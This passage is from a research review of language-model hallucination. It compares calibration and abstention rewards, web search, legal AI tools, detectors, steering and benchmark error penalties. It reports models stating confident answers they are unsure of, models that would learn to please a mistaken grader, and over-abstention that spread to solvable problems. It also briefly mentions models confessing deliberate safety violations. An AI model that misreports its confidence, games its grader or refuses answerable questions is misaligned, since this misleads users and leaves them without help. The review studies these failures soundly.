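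When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its stated confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the average probability it gave to the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than RLCR's 0.69. So the model already had a signal of whether its answers were right, but rewarding correctness hadn't taught it to report that signal. On this test, RLCR seems mainly to have taught it to do so, as the malfunction reading predicts. On the other tests, RLCR's stated confidence did better than the correctness-only model's token probabilities (0.68 against 0.60), so RLCR may have improved the signal too.

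RLCR only partly corrects the model's confidence. The calibration error of 0.21 on new subjects is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence expressed in the model's reasoning.

### Rewarding abstention

RLCR lets a model give a false answer as long as it states low confidence. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a model more for withholding an answer than for giving a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

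The training algorithm samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose one reply is "I don't know" and the rest are wrong. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, every reply scores −1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the three-valued reward, the abstention scores higher than the wrong answers, so training makes it more likely. If some replies are correct, they score higher than the abstention, and training pushes the model toward answering.

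Wei and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of factual questions, CRAG. The table gives averages over CRAG and three other sets, all of which the models answered without documents to consult.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
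| Llama, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two trained versions of each model differ only in whether an abstention gets a higher reward than an error. For Llama, rewarding abstentions more than errors lowered the share of wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%. When Llama did answer, the share it got right rose from 38% before training to 60% after, and Qwen's rose from 27% to 59%, so the models weren't just abstaining at random.

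Smaller changes in the reward also had the expected effect. In a version where Llama could consult documents, it got 26.9% of CRAG questions wrong when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, 19.4% when it was 0 and 15.8% when it was +0.5.

Training a model to imitate abstentions worked much less well. In R-Tuning, developers find questions that a model never gets right and train it to answer them with "I don't know". On GSM8K school mathematics problems, the original model solved 83.0% and got 16.3% wrong. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%, because the habit of abstaining had spread to problems it could solve. After training with the three-valued reward, which taught it to use some information about its chances of being right, it solved 84.6% and got 12.7% wrong.

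Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They put a confidence threshold t in the prompt, as in Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned nothing. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in four ways, three times each, and tested it on thresholds not used in training.

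On TriviaQA, the original model answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. The trained versions answered 28–46%, with error rates of 22–31%. They had learned to abstain, but raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions they answered by only about two percentage points, even in models whose reward had depended on the threshold. None of the planned comparisons showed that one training method was clearly better than another.

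One possible reason is that when every sampled reply is an answer, a correct one earns exactly one point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold. The model then can't learn anything about the penalty for an error by comparing replies within the group. It can learn from that penalty only when the group also includes some abstentions.

Terven and colleagues did better by leaving the original model unchanged and training a separate copy to judge its answers. On TriviaQA, this selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's judgement released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. But on a second question set, NQ-Open, even the selector scored slightly below a system that never answered. Its confidence scores had been calibrated on TriviaQA, and scores that are accurate on one set of questions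 may be too high on another.

### What the rewards caused

These experiments give strong evidence that a reward can cause falsehoods or prevent them. Copies of one model became more or less likely to state something false depending on what they were rewarded for, as the indifference reading predicts. That reading also predicts that the gains will be limited to questions similar to the training examples, but most of the evidence contradicts this. RLCR and the three-valued reward improved results on question sets outside their training, although Terven and colleagues' results on NQ-Open show that such improvement isn't guaranteed.

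The malfunction reading can explain the wider gains. A model that already has some information about its own reliability only needs to learn to use it, and what it learns can apply to new subjects. The token probabilities in the RLCR experiment are direct evidence that the model has such information. The two readings then describe different parts of one process, in which the model computes a rough signal of its reliability and the reward determines whether its answers depend on that signal.

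Training Llama with the three-valued reward removed more than half of its wrong answers, mostly by replacing them with abstentions. The share of right answers was almost unchanged, at 31.0% against 32.1%. The reward therefore helps explain why a model answers when it doesn't know, but the wrong guess still comes from missing facts, failed retrieval or misleading associations. None of these experiments changed the pretraining objective, so they can't show how much that objective contributes.

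### Truth or the grader

The model's reward always comes from a grader, which may be a person, a program with an answer key or another language model. The proof for RLCR applies to the grader's verdict, since p in the formula is the probability that an answer matches the reference answer. If the answer key contains a popular myth, the model maximizes its expected reward by repeating the myth and stating high confidence in it.

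Graders also make less dramatic mistakes. Terven and colleagues' program accepted only answers that matched a listed wording. They reviewed 150 replies by hand and found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. They chose the sample to include different kinds of case, so this isn't an overall error rate. But the same sort of matching supplied the rewards during training, and a model trained this way has some incentive to use the expected wording, and to abstain when it can produce the fact but not the listed wording.

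Human raters can share a user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some apparent sycophancy starts when raters prefer the answer they believe themselves, and expect the problem to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

Wei and colleagues had three different language models grade the answers to check that their results didn't depend on one grader. The share marked wrong stayed between 18% and 20%, so the model is unlikely to have learned the quirks of a single grader. But all three graders could mark the same common error as correct.

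The transfer to new question sets has the same limitation. It shows that the models learned something more general than one answer key, but the other keys are also mostly true and mostly agree with common beliefs. An experiment could distinguish predicting the truth from predicting the grader by training a model with a key that is consistently wrong about one subject, such as a family of medical myths, and correct about everything else. If the model then became confident in related myths that were not in the key, it would have learned to predict the grader. If its confidence in those myths stayed low, something in the model would be tracking the truth even on a subject where the model had been rewarded for falsehoods.

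## Remedies each reading recommends and how they have worked

If a model's falsehoods are local malfunctions, developers should supply the facts it lacks, catch its bad answers before users see them, and repair the part that failed. If they are symptoms of a truth-indifferent objective, developers should change what training and tests reward. In that case, someone should also check every answer against something outside the model, because the process that produces the answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

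Search is a remedy under both readings. A system can search before the model answers, to fill a gap, or afterwards, to check the answer.

### Retrieval and web search

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. A model asked when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* can then copy the year from a legal database instead of relying only on what its weights encode. Built-in web search is similar, except that the model usually determines whether to search and what to search for.

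In 2024 Hicks and colleagues argued that connecting chatbots to sources doesn't work very well. A model writes its database queries the way it writes everything else, by producing likely text, so it might produce the wrong query or misinterpret the result.

This was too pessimistic for short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. The test has an estimated error rate of about 3%, which leaves little room for improvement.

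In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) compared the same models with and without search. The current version of the paper reports experiments from August 2026. One set of 783 questions covered facts from before the models' training data ended, and another 288 covered facts that had changed since then, such as who heads a company.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Recent facts, built-in search | Recent facts, separate search |
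|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The last column shows the scores when software outside the model ran a Google search on every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. Scores rose by about 20 points or more. Much of the trouble with recent facts therefore came from how the built-in search worked rather than from the models' ability to use good information.

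Kale's analysis of failed searches partly supports Hicks and colleagues. Badly formed queries caused 50–60% of the failures on older facts. On recent facts, poor or outdated sources caused about as many failures as bad queries did. But in only 7–17% of failures, the model had the right information and didn't use it correctly. The models also answered 6–13% of the questions about recent facts without searching, and all of those answers were wrong.

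Kale also reports that search made the models' stated confidence less well calibrated, and attributes this to overconfidence, but the figures don't fit that explanation. GPT-5 was right about 90.7% of the older facts, so even if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 9.3 points. The reported calibration error was 17 points, so either the calibration figures cover different questions or some of the confidence was too low.

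### Long answers with citations

Search helps less when an answer makes many detailed claims. Fan and colleagues asked models for cited answers about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and set them programming tasks. Each conversation had two follow-up questions. An automated judge looked up the cited sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For code, it looked for invented packages and functions.

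Search cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But the rate was slightly higher with search than without it for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases (35.6% against 33.5%) and for Opus 4.5 on code (29.0% against 25.7%).

Search dealt with invented references much better than with invented details. The table shows how often claims about research papers failed each check.

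| Model | Bad reference | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The indifference reading seems to fit cases where a model finds a real paper and adds plausible details that aren't in it. But a mundane cause also contributed, which is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found and so often had no access to the full paper. The hallucination rates also count true claims with the wrong citation, so they don't measure falsehood alone.

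Supplying the documents directly doesn't eliminate hallucinations either. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found them in 12 of 40 answers to questions about a set of documents. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the user's files, had them in 2 of 15 answers, ChatGPT in 6 of 15 and Gemini in 4 of 10. The sample is too small to rank the products.

### Legal research tools

Some companies have marketed retrieval to lawyers as a way to get "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17–33% of them, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

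Some errors began with the search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name. By Fisher's standard this answer isn't bullshit, because a source constrained it.

Another error is harder to attribute to the search. Ask Practical Law AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The tool cited three articles, all of which discuss the change. It doesn't show which passages it gave the model, so we can't rule out that the crucial ones were missing. Magesh and colleagues also point out that a model trained on far more text supporting one rule than another may follow that text instead of the documents in its prompt.

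Newer tools seem to do better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialised products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. They were 78–81% accurate. They scored 74–78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI.

Vals AI didn't retest the products in the earlier study, though. It let companies withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all missing. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the 2024 results because they appear to describe older versions of the products. It also discusses a US appeals court's finding of errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. A single brief can't show how common such errors still are.

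Hicks and colleagues were wrong that connecting models to sources achieves little. But a weaker version of their claim holds up well: a model with access to the right source may still state something the source doesn't support.

### Detectors as filters

A filter scores each answer by how likely it is to be wrong and withholds those with the highest scores. The score can come from repeated sampling, as with semantic entropy, or from the model's internal states.

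Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, score a model's activations before it writes the first word of its answer. They train a probe on every layer and average the results. Averaging worked better than using the best single layer, and learning a separate weight for each layer improved the AUROC by at most 0.72 points out of 100. They tested the detector on four datasets and six models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 24 combinations.

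Eighteen of those combinations involved judging statements already in the prompt. Only the six with TruthfulQA tested whether the detector could predict errors in a model's own answers, which is what a filter needs to do. A detector that beats others can still be too inaccurate to use. Yona and colleagues' simulation showed that even a fairly good filter withholds many right answers.

A detector that runs before the model answers could instead trigger a search. A false alarm would then cause an unnecessary search, which Kale prices at about one US cent, rather than withhold a right answer. This might be a better use for an imperfect detector than withholding answers, at least where good sources exist.

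A second model can also check a finished answer. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search made five Qwen3 models better at detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations. The weaker models gained more than the stronger ones, which improved only a little, but could still do worse with search than the top models did without it. How well an outside check works therefore depends on the checking model's ability as well as on its sources.

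### Steering toward truth

The most direct repair is to change the model's activations while it writes. Inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, uses probes to find the attention heads whose activations best separate true from false statements, then shifts those activations in the "true" direction at every step.

Ying and colleagues' later steering results, with effects that were small or slightly harmful, give this approach little encouragement.

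Some later methods leave the activations alone and use them to choose between possible continuations. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, start from the idea that a successfully recalled fact should have a stable representation as it passes through the middle layers of the network. Where several next tokens are plausible, the model drafts a phrase from each, and their method picks the one with the highest

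log p(phrase) − α × D

where D measures how much the middle layers disagree about the phrase and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one phrase has a probability of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.4, and another has a probability of 0.3 and a disagreement of 0.1. With α at 2, they score −1.49 and −1.40, so the less likely phrase wins.

A variant that penalises unlikely phrases more heavily raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on TruthfulQA by 12.39 points. The score combines truthfulness with informativeness, so the model couldn't raise it by refusing to answer. But the best rival method came within 1.57 points, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on this measure.

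It is also unclear why the method helps with TruthfulQA. A model should recall a popular myth as easily as a fact, so the myth's representation should be stable too. The result is a reason to keep looking for a usable truth signal on myths, but it doesn't show that Subbalakshmi and colleagues have found one.

### Error penalties in tests and laboratories

The indifference reading mainly recommends that developers and evaluators stop rewarding guesses. Almost all the evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed rewarded them, but AA-Omniscience now penalises errors, and its results count toward Artificial Analysis's main ranking of models.

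Anthropic has adopted a similar measure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the key metric as correct answers minus incorrect ones. Anthropic also gives a net accuracy score for the later Mythos 5.1.

This is real progress, but it falls well short of the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed, because a net score with a fixed penalty can't show whether a model becomes more careful when errors are penalized more heavily. Adoption by one testing company and one laboratory also doesn't show that most influential tests have changed.

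A laboratory can report a net score without its models becoming more cautious. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score. Claude Fable 5.1 changed in much the same way on AA-Omniscience.

The change in measurement has not solved the problem of false confidence either. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model was unsure of an answer but stated it confidently, which is indifference to truth in the model's output.

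### What honesty costs in coverage

On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, so at most 32.7% of its replies were right. The main drawback of this caution is that the model may withhold right answers, and these figures don't show how many it withheld.

When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, it gave about 73% fewer wrong answers and 27% fewer right ones without an instruction to guess than with one. Many users would accept that tradeoff, but someone who can easily check the answers might not.

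Yona and colleagues find the same trade-off across models on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most frontier models seldom declined to answer and made many errors, while the models that made fewer errors declined often. No model combined high accuracy with few errors.

Gemini 4 Carbon, a later model, seems closer to that combination, judging by its results on AA-Omniscience. But the tests differ, and without knowing how many right answers Carbon withholds, we can't tell whether it has improved the trade-off or only moved to a more cautious point on it.

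Training for honesty may also affect a model's manner. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates and flatters markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but names "wet blanket" responses as an exception to the improvement. Training a model not to flatter people could plausibly make it needlessly discouraging, though the comparison doesn't show that this caused the exception.

### Expressing uncertainty instead of abstaining

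In May 2026, Yona and colleagues proposed an alternative to choosing between answering and abstaining. They would reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning would count as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers. If it states them all without qualification, the user gets 40 confident errors. If it abstains, the user loses 60 right answers. If it gives each answer and adds that it isn't sure, the user gets all 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a warning.

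They want a model's wording to match how much its answers vary, which they call faithful uncertainty. It is one part of metacognition, the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it. They argue that it is more achievable than separating right answers from wrong ones, because it requires only information already in the model.

Yona and colleagues cite the weaknesses of existing detectors and truth probes to show how hard that separation is. They also cite an experiment in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to misbehaviour. The models learned to report deliberate safety violations, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally.

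This evidence shows that current methods can't separate right from wrong answers well enough, but it doesn't rule out that better ones could. Yona and colleagues reply that this objection assumes a single representation of truth covering every obscure fact, which they doubt exists. Their doubt is reasonable for facts missing from the training data, but less so for Wikipedia facts, nearly all of which Calderon and colleagues found encoded in frontier models.

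Training a model to express its uncertainty faithfully may be hard even if it is possible in principle. If developers write "I'm not sure" into an example answer and the model later learns the fact, the example teaches it to express doubt about something it knows. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of how uncertain it is. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the model's uncertainty about a fact while keeping the question the same, and see whether the wording of its answer changed.

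Some people will also object that users prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues respond that a model could flag a single date or line of code and leave the rest of the answer alone. This seems sensible, but it would take experiments with users to find out whether people notice such warnings and act on them.

A more basic limitation is that redefining "hallucination" lowers the hallucination rate without removing any false statements, and hedges help only readers who take them into account. Yona and colleagues call falsehoods that a model states with full confidence "honest mistakes", and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

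They expect faithful uncertainty to matter even more for models with search. A model that can search doesn't need to store every fact, but something must still determine when to search and how much weight to give the results. Kale's models, for example, answered some questions about recent facts without searching. A model that had registered its uncertainty could have used it as a reason to search.

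### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it assumes | Falsehoods it reaches | Cost | Best current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and web search | A good source exists and the search finds it | Missing or outdated facts, invented references | Fees, delay, errors copied from sources | GPT-5's accuracy on older facts rose from 75.5% to 90.7% (Kale) |
| Detectors as filters | Wrong answers differ measurably from right ones, inside the model or across samples | Mostly guesses that vary between samples | Right answers withheld | Asking twice cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% (Kalai and colleagues) |
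| Steering and choosing by internal signals | The model represents truth, or something close to it, and doesn't fully use it | Facts encoded but not stated, perhaps some myths | Access to the model's internals, extra computation | A gain of 12.39 points on TruthfulQA, 1.57 more than the best rival (Subbalakshmi and colleagues) |
| Error penalties and honesty rewards | The model has some signal of its own reliability | Guesses made when that signal is weak | Some right answers lost | Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% (Wei and colleagues) |
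| Outside checks on finished answers | The checker is competent and has good sources | Anything a good source contradicts, including myths | Time, and a second model or a person | Search improved detection and correction in five Qwen3 models (*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*) |
| Faithful uncertainty | The model can report how much its answers would vary | Guesses, which it marks but doesn't remove | Readers must interpret the warnings | Rewarding accurate confidence cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on one test, a related but different goal (Damani and colleagues) |

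The evidence is strongest for search and for changes to the reward, and weakest for steering, which researchers have tested mainly on small open models. No single remedy addresses every kind of falsehood. Combining search with an error penalty would address missing facts and many guesses, but developers would still need a way to deal with myths that the model repeats confidently without looking them up.

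### When a remedy works and its reading is wrong

Under the malfunction reading, search supplies facts the model is missing, but it also corrects falsehoods that aren't malfunctions. If a company changed chief executives after a model was trained and the model names the old one, its memory may be working perfectly. Kale's separate search raised accuracy on such questions to between 85% and 91%.

The indifference reading recommends rewarding models for accurate confidence. This worked in Damani and colleagues' experiment, but partly by drawing on an existing signal of reliability, which the malfunction reading had predicted.

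A remedy's success therefore shows that it supplied something the model lacked or wasn't using, but doesn't show why. Developers can still match the remedy to the kind of falsehood without first settling which reading is correct.

Failures can be more informative about the readings. If a model has a passage saying that a court overturned a law and still presents the law as current, the error can't come from a missing fact. The model may have processed the passage badly, or the older and more common text in its training may have outweighed it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model passages about courts overturning both real and invented laws. If it made as many mistakes with the invented laws, the fault would lie in how it uses documents, but if it made most of them with the real laws, the older text would be the likely cause.
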